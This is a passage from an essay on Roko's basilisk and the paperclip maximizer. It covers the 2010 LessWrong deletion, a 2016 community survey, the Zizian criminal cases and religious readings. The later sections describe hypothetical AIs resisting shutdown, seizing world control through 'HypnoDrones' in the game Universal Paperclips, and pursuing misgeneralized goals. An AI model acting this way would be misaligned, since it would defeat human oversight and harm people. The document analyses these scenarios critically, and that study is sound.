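In an August 2014 Reddit comment, which LessWrong reprints at length, Yudkowsky wrote that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko. He said he had been shocked that someone who believed he had found an idea that would get people tortured had promptly posted it online. Yudkowsky said he never believed Roko's scenario, but he had automatically generalized from it to a class of similar scenarios and thought that some unknown one might work. He had forgotten that other readers would not make the same leap, so he had not made clear that he was not agreeing with Roko.

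He also argued that it did not matter how likely the idea was to be true, because nobody stood to gain from hearing it and even a small chance of harm was enough reason to remove the post. He compared posting the idea to spraying the deadly image on walls for innocent people to see, as the villains do in Langford's story.

Yudkowsky's words from 2010 partly support this explanation. In his reply, which concerns superintelligences in general, he wrote that people should ignore blackmail and that probably nobody knows enough to fall victim to it. He would be unlikely to write that if he accepted Roko's scenario. But he also wrote that "you have to be really clever to come up with a genuinely dangerous thought", and that he was disheartened to see people who were clever enough to do so but still unable to keep quiet. This most naturally means that he thought Roko had come up with one. The "hopefully"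 in the deletion notice gives a similar impression. If his later account is true, outsiders who concluded that he feared the argument were wrong, but they had some evidence for that conclusion.

Rob Bensinger defended the forum in a correction he published on LessWrong in October 2015, but he too thought Yudkowsky had handled the matter badly. He argued that if someone might have repaired Roko's argument and made it dangerous, Yudkowsky should not have scolded him for it on a public thread, and that if nobody could, years of censorship were a poor way to teach people to be careful with dangerous information. Yudkowsky himself has called removing the post "a huge mistake".

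People who had read the post and begun to worry had a good deal to gain from an open discussion of its faults, as the emails to RationalWiki suggest. The claim that nobody stood to gain may have been true only of people who had never heard of the basilisk.

### How the ban kept the errors in place

The LessWrong users who had taken part in the original discussion knew the most about it. Many had argued against Roko, but they could not point to their arguments, which Yudkowsky had deleted, or repeat them on the forum. When users there discussed Auerbach's article in July 2014, one complained that they still could not properly discuss why the basilisk would not work.

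About two and a half years after the deletion, Yudkowsky started an uncensored Reddit thread about the basilisk. According to RationalWiki, he repeatedly told his opponents there that their arguments were flawed but would not say how. In his 2014 explanation, he still withheld some objections in case the ones he gave contained a mistake that somebody could use to repair the basilisk. This was consistent with his views on dangerous information, but outsiders could not tell whether he was being cautious or was afraid.

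Yudkowsky objected to RationalWiki's account of the basilisk. *Todays xkcd*, a LessWrong thread about a 2014 comic strip that mentions the basilisk, reports that Reddit moderators removed one of his comments for pursuing a "personal vendetta" against RationalWiki, and later restored it. One user in the thread allowed that RationalWiki might have misrepresented the basilisk, but thought Yudkowsky could not complain that people learned about it there when he had censored discussion of it on his own forum for years.

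RationalWiki's account had been circulating for almost five years by the time Bensinger announced that the ban was over and LessWrong had its own page about the basilisk. He put much of the blame for what he called a mythology on LessWrong's moderation.

### What Roko concluded

Accounts differ most clearly on what Roko wanted people to do. *Business Insider* told readers in August 2014 that they had "better help the robots make the world a better place", or the robots would kill them. The website Outer Places said Roko claimed that everyone should work to appease an all-powerful AI. Bensinger replied that Roko had argued the opposite and that these writers had confused the statement "P implies Q" with the argument "P, therefore Q".

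Roko claimed that if people built the kind of AI Yudkowsky proposed, it would punish those who held back from helping. He could claim this without recommending either the AI or the punishment. A writer who assumes that the AI will be built concludes that the punishment is coming and that people had better help. Someone who accepts the same claim but finds the punishment intolerable can conclude that people should make sure this AI is never built, by building something else or nothing at all.

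The surviving comments support Bensinger's account. One commenter said threats of torture were more likely to bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates than to raise more money for it. Roko agreed and said he was "on the side of the mob". He wanted the AI's designers to replace humanity's extrapolated wishes with a goal that would not let the AI use "negative incentives" on people trying to reduce the risk. The post also undercuts the advice later writers attributed to him, because in it he warned that giving more out of fear might only make punishment more likely.

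Bensinger's and LessWrong's accounts both leave out the lottery ticket, which Roko offered donors as a cheap way to satisfy the AI. That offer makes sense only if the threat might be real, so the post gives some support to writers who say he looked for a way to appease the AI. He objected to one design for a superintelligence, so it would be a mistake to describe him as opposed to building any.

Bensinger thought the mistake had spread from RationalWiki, whose introduction had called the basilisk "an argument used" to persuade people to adopt certain beliefs about AI or even to donate money. The introduction named nobody who had used the argument this way, but other websites repeated the claim. Bensinger pointed out that using a bad argument to extort money is a much more serious offence than owning a website where somebody once posted one.

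The introduction to RationalWiki's later version no longer claims that anyone used the argument to raise money, but it still presents the basilisk as a reason to support developing such AI. A journalist who read only the introduction would have missed that, further down, the article quotes Roko's wish to replace the AI's goal and says he was partly trying to point out a flaw in Yudkowsky's plan.

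Later versions also widened the group of people at risk. Roko had written about potential donors to the Singularity Institute. A 2023 blog post by The Daily Omnivore said the AI would punish everyone who had heard of it and "failed to work tirelessly" to bring it into existence, a phrase Wikipedia still uses. This wider group could include anyone who read about the AI in a magazine or an encyclopedia, though few of those readers were potential donors.

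### Whether LessWrong users accepted the argument

RationalWiki's first editor wrote that LessWrong members really did believe in the basilisk. According to LessWrong, users broadly rejected it, and people who claim otherwise have never offered any evidence except the ban. Auerbach wrote that "at least some" members believed everything the basilisk required.

Roko's argument had plenty of critics from the beginning, and a few readers who took it seriously. The best evidence for this is that the two hostile sources agree on it. RationalWiki's editors had no wish to flatter LessWrong, yet they report that the comments on the original post contained extensive refutations, and that other commenters complained Roko had put them in greater danger by making them read it.

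Auerbach was right that "at least some" users took the basilisk seriously. LessWrong's own page quotes the user Gwern, who wrote that only a few people there seemed to take it very seriously, and Roko's estimate of one in 500 is further evidence that doesn't depend on the ban. But the article's subtitle, which appears in the reference list of *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, suggested much more than "at least some" by asking why "techno-futurists" were so freaked out. Auerbach also passed on a friend's remark that belief in the basilisk might be a "referendum on autism". Bensinger objected that the article gave too little attention to how many users, if any, believed in the basilisk, which one would need to know before explaining why they did.

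Bensinger also pointed out that anyone with a few points from other users' votes could publish on LessWrong, so Roko's post did not show that anyone else endorsed the idea. Yudkowsky's reaction is harder to dismiss because he was responsible for the forum's policy and its best-known ideas. His reaction shows that one influential person thought the subject dangerous, but it is weak evidence of what other members thought.

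### From nightmares to breakdowns

The claim about psychological harm grew with retelling. Auerbach wrote that, according to Yudkowsky, Roko had given several users nightmares and brought them to the point of breakdown. The *Observer* reported a rumour that a reader had suffered a nervous breakdown. An earlier version of the Wikipedia article attributed the breakdown claim to Yudkowsky, although none of the sources it cited for the claim contained such a statement from him.

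| Account | Who suffered | What they suffered |
|---|---|---|
| Roko's post, July 2010 | One person at the institute | Severe worry and terrible nightmares |
| Yudkowsky's deletion notice, July 2010 | "At least some readers" | "Actual psychological damage" |
| RationalWiki, by June 2014 | Some people familiar with LessWrong's ideas | "Serious psychological distress" |
| Auerbach, July 2014 | Several LessWrong users | Nightmares, to the point of breakdown |
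| The *Observer* | One reader, according to rumour | A nervous breakdown |
| Wikipedia, earlier version | Some readers, according to Yudkowsky | Nervous breakdowns |

Yudkowsky made the first big change to the story, though defenders of LessWrong have treated the whole sequence as an exaggeration of Roko's one sentence. The person Roko mentioned was already having nightmares when Roko wrote the post, so the post cannot have caused them. The deletion notice, however, claims that the post itself had harmed more than one reader. Neither Bensinger's correction nor LessWrong's page mentions the notice. Auerbach's "several" users looks like a reasonable paraphrase of it, but the reference to breakdowns does not, since neither the notice nor the angry reply mentions any.

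The notice may not have been accurate. Yudkowsky wrote it within hours of the post's appearance and gave no details of the people affected. In 2014 he wrote that, so far as he knew, "nobody has actually been bitten by it". He may have meant only that no AI had blackmailed anyone, but if he also meant that nobody had been distressed, the statement conflicts with the notice.

### Retellings since the correction

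The older story has survived even though later writers could consult the original reply, Bensinger's correction and LessWrong's own page. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* quotes Yudkowsky's reply but skips from "you idiot" to the sentence about a genuinely dangerous thought. It leaves out the part where he says that people should ignore acausal blackmail and doubts that anybody knows enough to be at risk. The shortened quotation reads like an outburst from someone who thinks Roko is right.

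In *Roko's Basilisk: The Thought Experiment That Could Enslave The Human Race*, the website Grunge, citing *Slate*, says the post caused so much "uproar and stress in users" that Yudkowsky deleted it. Auerbach's *Slate* article had attributed the claim about users' distress to Yudkowsky, but Grunge omits the attribution and presents the distress as fact.

A writer who consults LessWrong's account may still present the basilisk as something its users believed. *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, a blog post that mentions Yudkowsky's recent book, repeats LessWrong's explanation of the ban almost word for word but calls the basilisk a "belief" that comes from his website. The idea did come from the website, but according to the same LessWrong page, users there broadly rejected it.

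Wikipedia's article now includes most of the correction. It mentions one person with nightmares, says that people later dismissed the reports of panicked users as exaggerated or inconsequential, and attributes to Bensinger the view that Roko was arguing against building such an AI. But it still says that, according to Roko, anyone who read his post would have to work to create the AI or face punishment. These two accounts of what Roko concluded appear a few sentences apart, and the article doesn't explain how they fit together.

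## Who believed the basilisk: surveys, case reports and religious readings

People argued for six years about how many LessWrong users believed in the basilisk, though nobody had counted them. In 2016 the organizer of a community survey asked. The other evidence consists of scattered reports of distress, including one from a blogger whose associates face murder charges. Scholars have studied the basilisk as a religious story, working largely from forum threads.

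### The 2016 survey

The 2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey, which anyone could take until 1 May, drew 3,083 responses. "Diaspora" meant people who had drifted away from LessWrong to related blogs and groups. Only 13% of those who said how often they read LessWrong were regular readers, while 64% regularly read Slate Star Codex, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. The organizer put in seven questions about the basilisk, on the grounds that one or two would leave too much room for speculation. These four bear most directly on belief and anxiety:

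| Question | Yes | Qualified yes | No | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you know what Roko's Basilisk thought experiment is? | 73.2% | 7.6% (had only heard of it) | 19.2% | 2,077 |
| Do you think Roko's argument for the Basilisk is correct? | 5.1% | 23.1% (but its conclusions do not apply, for other reasons) | 71.8% | 1,469 |
| Have you ever felt any sort of anxiety about the Basilisk? | 8.8% | 11.8% (but only because I worry about everything) | 79.4% | 1,606 |
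| Are you currently worrying about the Basilisk? | 1.8% | 3.7% (but only because I worry about everything) | 94.5% | 1,611 |

Seventy-five people (5.1%) called the argument correct without qualification, but some of them probably did not mean it. Eight of them had said that they had heard of the basilisk but did not know what it was. A few per cent of people in any large survey give absurd answers, and the organizer regretted not having asked whether Barack Obama is a hippopotamus, to see how many would say yes. The survey did ask about a story that does not exist. Seven people claimed to have read all of it, and only one of them also called Roko's argument correct. But someone could have given a joke answer about the basilisk and still answered the question about the story honestly.

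Believers may also have kept quiet. Only eight people skipped the question about whether they knew of the basilisk and then answered the next part of the survey, but others could have lied or quit the survey at that point.

The qualified yes is harder to interpret because it fits both someone who thinks Roko reasoned correctly from false premises and someone who thinks the threat is real but refuses to give in to it. Counting everyone who gave this answer as a believer would raise the total to 28%. However, they were about as likely to donate to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organization, as people who rejected the argument, which suggests that most of them did not feel threatened.

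Not everyone who accepted the argument feared it, either. When the organizer asked whether thought experiments like the basilisk are dangerous, 36 of the 75 believers said they were dangerous for reasons of decision theory, which is the danger Roko described. Those 36 were about 2.5% of the people who gave an opinion on his argument. Another 163 people saw the same danger but did not call Roko's argument correct. Yudkowsky has claimed a similar position for himself, that this version fails but another might work. A further 253 people said such ideas are dangerous because they make everybody involved look foolish, and just over half of those who answered saw no danger.

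### How long people worried

About one in five respondents had felt some anxiety about the basilisk, but this could include a moment's unease, so the organizer also asked how long they had worried about it at most. Of the 1,518 people who answered, 93 had worried for a day or more, 13 for a month or more, and 4 for years.

According to the organizer's analysis, 94% of the people who worried did so for an hour at most, but that figure includes the 714 people who said they had never worried. Without them, it is 88%. The answers to the two questions are also inconsistent, since 331 people said they had felt anxiety but 804 said how long they had worried. Perhaps many of them counted time spent thinking about the puzzle. This is less likely for those who reported long periods of worry, because few people would spend a month on the basilisk out of curiosity.

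The organizer also found that respondents who reported autism were somewhat more likely to have felt anxious about the basilisk, and that those who reported anxiety disorders or obsessive-compulsive disorder were much more likely to. This counts against the remark Auerbach relayed in *Slate*, that belief in the basilisk might be a "referendum on autism". In 2015, a LessWrong commenter had described one person whom the basilisk had upset badly as, in the commenter's impression, not autistic but prone to very strong emotions, anxiety and obsession.

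Critics had suggested that MIRI profited from the fear. Believers were about twice as likely as others to donate to MIRI, and so were people who had ever worried about the basilisk. But believers gave $6,601, about 5% of all reported donations, which roughly matched their share of respondents. The organizer thought that people capable of worrying about the basilisk were likely to worry about AI in general and to donate for that reason. The survey cannot separate the two motives, and one invented donation could distort the totals.

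### What the percentages leave out

The respondents chose to take part, so the percentages may not represent even the 2016 community. They represent LessWrong in July 2010 less well, because people whom the post had badly frightened had good reason to leave, as Roko did, and many respondents had probably never used the forum when he posted. About 20% of those who named a source said they had read the argument in Roko's own post, but Yudkowsky deleted it within four hours, so most of them must have seen a copy. Almost as many named RationalWiki, and only 4% named a news article.

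The survey rules out some of the bolder claims about belief in the basilisk. It is very unlikely that most LessWrong users accepted the argument, since 72% rejected it in an anonymous questionnaire. Some people did take the idea seriously, unless all those who reported long periods of worry were joking. However, the results do not show that one user in twenty believed in the basilisk.

The individual reports fit this picture, including the nightmares Roko mentioned and the emails that frightened readers sent RationalWiki. Gwern thought few users took the basilisk very seriously, and he found it funny that people claimed to know exactly whom it affected when they didn't know anyone it had affected. None of these reports includes a medical history, so a reader cannot tell whether the basilisk made a healthy person ill or gave an anxious person something new to worry about.

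### Ziz LaSota and the Zizians

The best-known person to have described such a fear is Ziz LaSota, a blogger from the rationalist community, the loose network around LessWrong. In 2025 *The New York Times* reported that LaSota had been preoccupied with the basilisk and quoted her blog, where she wrote that she had come to believe a coalition of hostile AIs would torture her "until the end of the universe" if she kept trying to save the world.

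In Roko's story, a benevolent AI punishes people who did too little to save the world, whereas LaSota expected hostile AIs to punish her for trying. Her version would therefore give a believer a reason to stop helping, rather than a reason to help as Roko's would. The coalition she feared resembles the rival AI that critics invented to show that such threats cancel out, but she evidently did not think they did.

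The Independent's *Members of Zizians group attend hearing ahead of Maryland trespassing trial*, an Associated Press report from January 2026, describes the Zizians as young computer scientists who came together over radical beliefs about veganism, gender identity and AI. Authorities call LaSota the group's apparent leader and link the group to six deaths, including those of two members.

The criminal cases have moved slowly. In June 2026, a Pennsylvania prosecutor charged Michelle Zajko, a member of the group, with murdering her parents (Keays, 2026, *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged*). In September, the court in Vermont held its first hearing in more than a year in the case of Teresa Youngblut, who could face the death penalty if convicted (Keays, 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*).

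| Deaths | Latest reported position |
|---|---|
| A member of the group, during an attack on a landlord in California, 2022 | Two other members were awaiting trial in January 2026 |
| Zajko's parents, in Pennsylvania, 2022 | Zajko faces two counts of first-degree murder |
| The same landlord, in California, January 2025 | Prosecutors have charged another member with killing him |
| Border Patrol agent David Maland and Felix Bauckholt, a member, in a shootout in Vermont, January 2025 | Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murder and had not stood trial by late September 2026 |

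Prosecutors have not charged LaSota with any of the killings. Citing the *Baltimore Banner*, Moise (2026), in *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare*, reports that LaSota asked at a hearing on 12 November 2026 to defend herself against a federal charge of illegally possessing guns and ammunition. She has pleaded not guilty and faces up to 15 years in prison. *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself*, an article by Ngo that is openly hostile to the group, adds that a separate state case against her in Maryland stopped in August. It also reports that prosecutors suggest in court filings that she connects the cases, an allegation not yet tested at a trial for any of the deaths.

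Even the events in Vermont are in dispute. According to court records described in NEPM's *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting* (2026), Youngblut got out of the car and fired at the agents without warning, and agents shot Bauckholt, who was trying to draw a gun. Officers had said they stopped the car because a database wrongly listed Bauckholt's visa as expired. Youngblut's lawyers replied in a July 2026 motion that the agents already knew the visa was valid and had decided to remove the pair by force on suspicion of smuggling.

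### Whether the basilisk caused anything

The quotation from LaSota's blog is good evidence that an idea similar to the basilisk distressed her, but it does little to show that the idea led to a death. Her stated belief gave her a reason to abandon her efforts to save the world, and it is hard to see how it would lead anyone to attack a landlord or shoot at a border agent. Showing that it did would require evidence that the people accused of the killings held the belief and that it influenced their decisions. Prosecutors' and defence lawyers' accounts of the Vermont shooting concern a traffic stop, a visa and a gun.

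The group had many other unusual ideas. HuffPost Greece's *Συνελήφθη η ηγέτης της αίρεσης Zizians* describes a theory on LaSota's blog that the two hemispheres of a brain can have different values and genders and often want to kill each other. It also mentions radical veganism, anarchist beliefs and LaSota's hostility to people who study human reasoning and worry about AI. The basilisk was the most famous of several violent ideas that someone searching the blog after the killings could have found.

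Almost none of the other people who know the thought experiment have joined anything like the Zizians, which supports the same conclusion. In the 2016 survey alone, 1,521 people said they knew it, and many more have since heard of it from magazines and songs. The basilisk could still contribute in rare cases, because an idea that is harmless to most people could matter to someone who is isolated or already unwell. But the Zizians are one small group with a dozen other influences, so nobody can say how much the basilisk contributed.

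Anna Salamon, who directs the Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian organization that teaches reasoning, gave *The New York Times* a broader explanation. She pointed to the all-or-nothing belief that AI will either solve every problem or kill everyone, which she considered "a chunk of the way toward doomsday cult dynamics". Her comment carries some weight because she comes from the same community and had no obvious interest in making it look bad. Her explanation is also plausible, since a person who thinks everything is at stake can justify almost any sacrifice, including other people's. However, that belief is much more common than belief in the basilisk, and most people who hold it have hurt nobody, so it could be one condition among several. Salamon was also describing the belief's effect on people, which could be the same if the belief were true.

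### The basilisk as implicit religion

Scholars of religion have mostly not asked how many people believed in the basilisk. In *dont read this post*, Singler (2016) announced a conference paper on the thought experiment's similarities with theological argument, and on how members of forums such as LessWrong draw a moral boundary between the religious and the secular. She said the paper would not debate the thought experiment's logic or validity. The finished article, *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, appeared in the journal *Implicit Religion* in 2017.

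The Last Word on Nothing's *Who’s Afraid of Roko’s Basilisk?* quotes Singler as calling the narrative "an example of implicit religion". She contrasts the story with the forum it came from, whose users aimed to perfect human rationality and derided religion. One of them still came up with a superhuman being that judges people by how they served it and punishes them after death, and the idea frightened some of the others. Singler finds it interesting that such a story appeared in AI research, a field that many people consider secular because it deals with technology.

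Singler's references include RationalWiki's copy of Roko's post, a screenshot of Yudkowsky's reply, LessWrong's own account, Auerbach's article and two threads from a Reddit forum about the basilisk, including one in which a user offers a way of slaying it. They do not include the 2016 survey. The sources she cites are good for studying how people told the story and argued with it, but less suitable for judging how widely the anxiety spread, because people who were unconcerned by the basilisk seldom wrote about it.

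The article also uses "the Singularity" as a name for the superintelligence itself, and treats expectations about it "as a being with agency" as an example of implicit religion. Writers on AI more often use the word for an event, the point at which machines begin to improve faster than people can follow. The difference hardly affects the religious reading of the basilisk, which is a being with agency, but it matters if that reading is extended to everyone who expects a singularity, because an event cannot judge people.

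In a later interview with Farsight, a magazine about the future, Singler counted the basilisk among stories of AI as an eternal tormentor. She gave a more modest explanation there, that people speculating about an enormous power reach for analogies that seem to suit it, and that in Europe and North America these come mainly from a Protestant tradition. On this account, storytellers need not be religious to borrow the idea of hell when they picture an all-powerful punisher.

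### Vernacular theology and apocalyptic rhetoric

In *Punished by the Future*, a paper for a 2026 anthropology conference, Kwiatkowski calls the basilisk a "vernacular theology", roughly a theology that ordinary people make for themselves outside any church. In his analysis, the story creates a loop in time. People treat a hypothetical future machine as though it were already real, and so come to see themselves as resources whose worth depends on their usefulness to it. He thinks the horror of the basilisk includes both a fear of punishment and a crisis about what one can know, and he reads the story as the dark counterpart of Silicon Valley's utopian hopes.

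Kwiatkowski analyzes the discourse of online rationalist communities and of threads in which people react to the basilisk. Such threads overrepresent strong reactions. His description fits someone in the grip of the idea well, and LaSota's sentence about endless torture could illustrate it. He writes that the basilisk reveals how digital communities "ritualize the surrender of human agency to the Algorithm", but most of the people in the survey had rejected the argument, so his description fits the wider community badly.

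The basilisk has a smaller part in the argument of Isbrücker (2024), *There's a Basilisk in the Bathwater*, an essay in the journal *Religions*. Isbrücker follows apocalyptic language about AI across several fields, using Roko's story as one example of public rhetoric, and asks how such language has affected recent technology. Isbrücker concludes that utopian and apocalyptic talk hides how well the technology works and attributes agency to "what is functionally still just a tool", whose use depends on its designers and users.

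A study of rhetoric can support the first half of that claim by showing that writers describe AI as a saviour or destroyer where a description of its actual performance would be more useful. The second half is a claim about engineering. Finding out whether an AI system only ever does what its designers and users intend requires examining the system, because people could use apocalyptic language about a machine whether or not it is a mere tool.

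### From religious form to false belief

People who tell the basilisk story do not necessarily believe it, even if it has a religious form. Roko used it as an objection to a particular design for an AI. One respondent to the 2016 survey, a member of the community, noticed the same likeness to religion as the scholars did, writing that the basilisk set a "Rational Devil" against the superintelligence's "Rational Messiah". The respondent felt no temptation to believe in the basilisk and called it silly and mildly off-putting.

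A defender of Singler's reading could reply that implicit religion is about commitments rather than belief in one story. Someone might laugh at the basilisk and still expect AI to end death or the world, choose a career accordingly, and give away much of their income. This reply is fair, and no survey about the basilisk can refute it. But the evidence for Singler's reading would then have to come from what people believe about AI in general and how they live, and a story that most of them reject would add little.

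Other writers go further and treat concern about AI risk as a religion in order to discredit it. A Social Science Research Council essay calls the superintelligence that "AI doomers" fear a quasi-magical entity, then cites Wikipedia's list of more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world. A Religion News Service commentary discusses *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a recent book that warns against building superintelligence, and likens the book's co-author to the biblical prophet Jonah. The commentary draws on the science writer Adam Becker, who argues that people who predict destruction by AI serve the same interests as those who promise salvation by it.

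The list of failed dates is an excellent reason to doubt someone if all you know about him is that he predicts the end of the world. But the list could never have included a successful prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to add it. Many of the entries also rest on readings of scripture, so a critic can check only the date. Warnings about nuclear war are apocalyptic in form too, but they rest on weapons that exist. Becker's point about interests has a similar limit, since a prediction can be convenient for an AI company and still be true.

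A more careful version of the argument concerns why people hold the belief. If people brought up on stories of judgement tend to expect a godlike AI whatever the evidence, the fact that many of them expect one would tell us very little. Researchers could test this by comparing people with different religious upbringings, or by checking whether believers change their minds when the technology develops differently from what they predicted. Forum threads seldom contain the information needed for either test.

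Even if the tests came out as the critics expect, they would reduce the weight of the believers' opinions but not the strength of their arguments. The paperclip story, for example, relies on the claim that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to resist being switched off. A critic can dispute that claim by showing that real AI systems do not pursue goals in this way, or that designers can remove the incentive. Neither objection depends on the religious background of the person who made the claim.

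## Paperclips, comics, songs and television: what popular versions keep and drop

Bostrom describes the paperclip machine in only two sentences of his 2003 paper, and he doesn't say in either one what happens to people. Readers can infer that nobody survives when a machine turns the whole earth into factories.

Know Your Meme's *Paperclip Maximizer*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of internet culture, wrongly attributes to Bostrom's 2003 paper a passage in which the AI realizes that people might switch it off and that human bodies contain atoms it could make into paperclips. TDWI's *Paperclips and the End of the World* (2026), a retelling for people who work with data, also dates the story to 2003 and has the machine use the atoms in human bodies. Adding this detail does not weaken the argument. A bigger change is that Know Your Meme describes a machine designed solely to make paperclips,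 whereas the programmers in Bostrom's paper had been trying to build something that would benefit humanity.

The paperclip story was circulating online well before Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to Know Your Meme, LessWrong's wiki had an entry on it by April 2009, and a link to that entry drew about 450 comments on a Reddit forum for programmers in 2010. In the book, the machine converts "first the Earth and then increasingly large chunks of the observable universe into paperclips". Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk* quotes this passage in an essay about a computer game in which players carry out the conversion.

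### Universal Paperclips

The game designer Frank Lantz, who directed New York University's Game Center, released *Universal Paperclips* on 9 October 2017. It is a free browser game that consists almost entirely of text and numbers. It belongs to the clicker genre, in which players press a button to increase a number and spend what they earn to increase it faster.

50 Years of Text Games' *2017*, a history of the game Universal Paperclips, describes its stages. At first each click makes one paperclip, which the player sells to buy more wire. The profits pay for machines that make clips on their own, and later for computing power, which opens up research projects. The AI gets more computing power as humans trust it more, so the player does them favours, earning 12 points of trust for bringing about world peace and 20 for curing male baldness. The player eventually releases "HypnoDrones", which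 put the world under the AI's control, then turns the earth into wire and sends self-copying probes into space. The game ends when the universe has no matter left and the player has made 30 septendecillion clips, a three followed by 55 zeroes.

*On mouse clicks and paperclips* (2018) gives Lantz's figure of about 1.2 million players for Universal Paperclips by April 2018. 50 Years of Text Games later gave a total of two million without naming a source. Neither figure measures how many players reached the drones.

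In GamesBeat's *This clicker game lets you take over the world with paper clips*, Lantz said he had been following the debate about AI safety and thought it a perfect theme for the genre. He said a clicker game gives people "direct, first-hand experience" of being a disembodied intelligence in ruthless pursuit of an arbitrary goal. Players have no use for the paperclips, but those who want the number to go up soon find reasons to collect money, computing power and trust. Vice compared this with the basic drives that the scientist Stephen Omohundro expected AI systems to have, including self-improvement, hoarding and a refusal to let anyone change the main goal. It observed that most people who play games already know these drives. In *The Ontology of Incremental Games*, Schmalzer makes a similar case at greater length, arguing that the genre casts the player as a computer and teaches the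 player to think like one.

The game therefore preserves instrumental convergence very well, because players work it out for themselves. It also helps answer people who think that no clever machine would pursue such a stupid goal. Lantz pointed out that his players are intelligent and yet "completely and utterly entranced by this arbitrary goal". This is a good reply but a limited one, because players pursue the goal for enjoyment and stop after some hours. Their behaviour shows that an intelligent mind can pursue an arbitrary goal for that long, but not that a mind could have such a goal as its only one.

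The game leaves out Bostrom's programmers and their mistake. It begins with a button marked "Make Paperclip" and never explains why the AI wants paperclips. Some press coverage did include the programmers. Business Insider's *A seemingly benign viral game about paperclips* quoted Bostrom's sentences about the well-meaning team at length.

Lantz also added a complication missing from Bostrom's two sentences. Players can make their space probes more efficient by giving them more independence, but then more of the probes undergo "value drift", turn against the mission and start a war. The player has lost 5.9 octillion of 77.6 octillion probes this way, about one in thirteen, on one late screen reproduced in 50 Years of Text Games. The paperclip AI then has the same problem as its makers, because it has built machines whose goals it did not choose.

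### Companies as paperclip maximizers

By the end of 2017, two science fiction writers had argued that machines of this kind already exist, in the form of companies. Ted Chiang's essay for BuzzFeed News, *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), does not mention paperclips. He starts from a version told by Elon Musk, in which an AI given the task of picking strawberries destroys civilization to cover the earth with strawberry fields. Chiang argues that technology companies pursue their goals just as single-mindedly.

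The strawberry AI lacks what Chiang calls insight, the ability to step back and ask whether a course of action is a good idea. He once found it odd that a machine could solve problems no human could and still lack insight, but then he decided that companies lack it too. The people who run them are presumably capable of insight, but capitalism does not reward them for using it. He thought fears of AI were probably genuine and reflected the attitudes of the people who held them. He rejected the suspicion that technology companies spread these fears to distract the public from their own conduct, partly because Mark Zuckerberg, who had the most to gain from a distraction, was complacent about AI.

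Later that month, Charles Stross compared companies to paperclip maximizers in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk at a hackers' congress in Leipzig. He called companies "very old, very slow" AIs. One makes electric cars and another sells life insurance, but each must bring in revenue or go bust, so revenue, he argued, is their equivalent of paperclips. They usually pursue it through their stated business, but sometimes they change their surroundings instead, as when car makers lobby for laws that favour cars over trams. Stross conceded that the car industry alone is not a pure paperclip maximizer, but he saw the outline of one in its combination with oil companies, road builders and insurers, which by his count kills around one and a quarter million people a year.

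The comparison caught on quickly. Boing Boing (2017) reported the talk within days and counted Stross and Chiang among those who see companies as "slow AIs". Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* recommended the talk to economists. O'Reilly's *Maximizing paper clips* applied the idea to financial software, arguing that it is most dangerous when it works properly, because it then maximizes short-term shareholder value and ignores everything else. Mishra's *Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers* (2025) still recommended Stross's argument to people in education.

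Chiang's argument also changed in retelling. He had criticized doomsday warnings, and his essay ended by asking companies "not to abandon capitalism completely, just to rethink" how they practise it. The headline of Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017) instead presented him as warning that "predatory capitalism" would bring about that destruction.

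The corporate version keeps the idea that a system can do enormous harm without malice by pursuing one measure of success, but it drops the superintelligence. Bostrom had explained in 2003 that companies do not qualify as superintelligences because they are too loosely integrated to count as intellects and are worse than a single person at many things. Companies are also less worrying than a paperclip maximizer because they are easier to stop and tend not to last as long. Stross himself mentioned that the typical life span of a company on the S&P 500 share index had fallen from 60 years in the 1950s to less than 20, and that a company can get rid of a chief executive who damages it.

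The goal has also changed. The goal of Bostrom's machine is useless, and money would only be a means to it, whereas a company's goal is money. Lantz's game keeps the two goals separate. Rhizome's reviewer had to learn to put paperclips ahead of wealth, and in the later stages the player pays for new factories in clips. The reviewer still agreed with those who call Bostrom's thought experiment "a horror story about accumulation".

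One reader in *Dude you broke the future*, a MetaFilter discussion of the talk, objected that companies have to respond to customers, rivals and society, whereas the paperclip story centers on a goal that no outside feedback can change. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) was more sympathetic. It grouped companies, future AIs and evolution as "non-human optimizers", which one would expect to be alike in some ways, but warned against taking the comparison too far.

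This seems right, and it leaves open what the likeness implies about AI. Chiang used it to argue that people should worry about companies instead of superintelligence. But a fear can reflect the character of the people who have it and still be justified, so his account of where the fear comes from cannot settle whether the danger is real. He also said that society had failed to teach companies ethics. If that is true, and companies are slow AIs, their record is a reason to expect trouble from faster AIs.

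### The dispute over the moral

In October 2022, Yudkowsky complained on Twitter that people had been drawing the wrong lesson from the paperclip story. He objected to the version in which a machine takes an order too literally. *The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment*, a LessWrong post that shares his complaint, retells that version. John asks his superintelligent AI, Mary, to get him as many paperclips as she can. She empties his bank account to buy millions, then trades Bitcoin to pay for more, opens factories, and begins turning cars and buildings into paperclips. The moral is to word requests carefully. Arun, in *Let's make paperclips!*, similarly introduces the story as one about "poorly specified artificial intelligence". Other retellings leave out the order. In Innovation Toronto's *Techies do not believe that artificial intelligence will run out of control*, the AI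 just "decides to amass as many paperclips as possible".

Yudkowsky said he had meant a different scenario, in which people try to give an AI a sensible goal, but the process that produces the AI leaves it with another goal that looks completely arbitrary to them. Suppose a company tries to train an AI to please customers by rewarding it for high ratings. The AI might instead acquire the goal of producing some odd thing that happened to accompany high ratings during training. It would behave well as long as the two went together, but once it was powerful enough, it would fill the world with the odd thing. Wording the company's goal more carefully would not have helped, because the AI never adopted that goal.

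Researchers call this a failure of inner alignment. A failure of outer alignment is one in which people specify the wrong goal and the AI faithfully pursues it. The versions of the story differ in who or what is at fault, and so in the remedy they suggest:

| Version | Where the goal comes from | What might have prevented the disaster |
|---|---|---|
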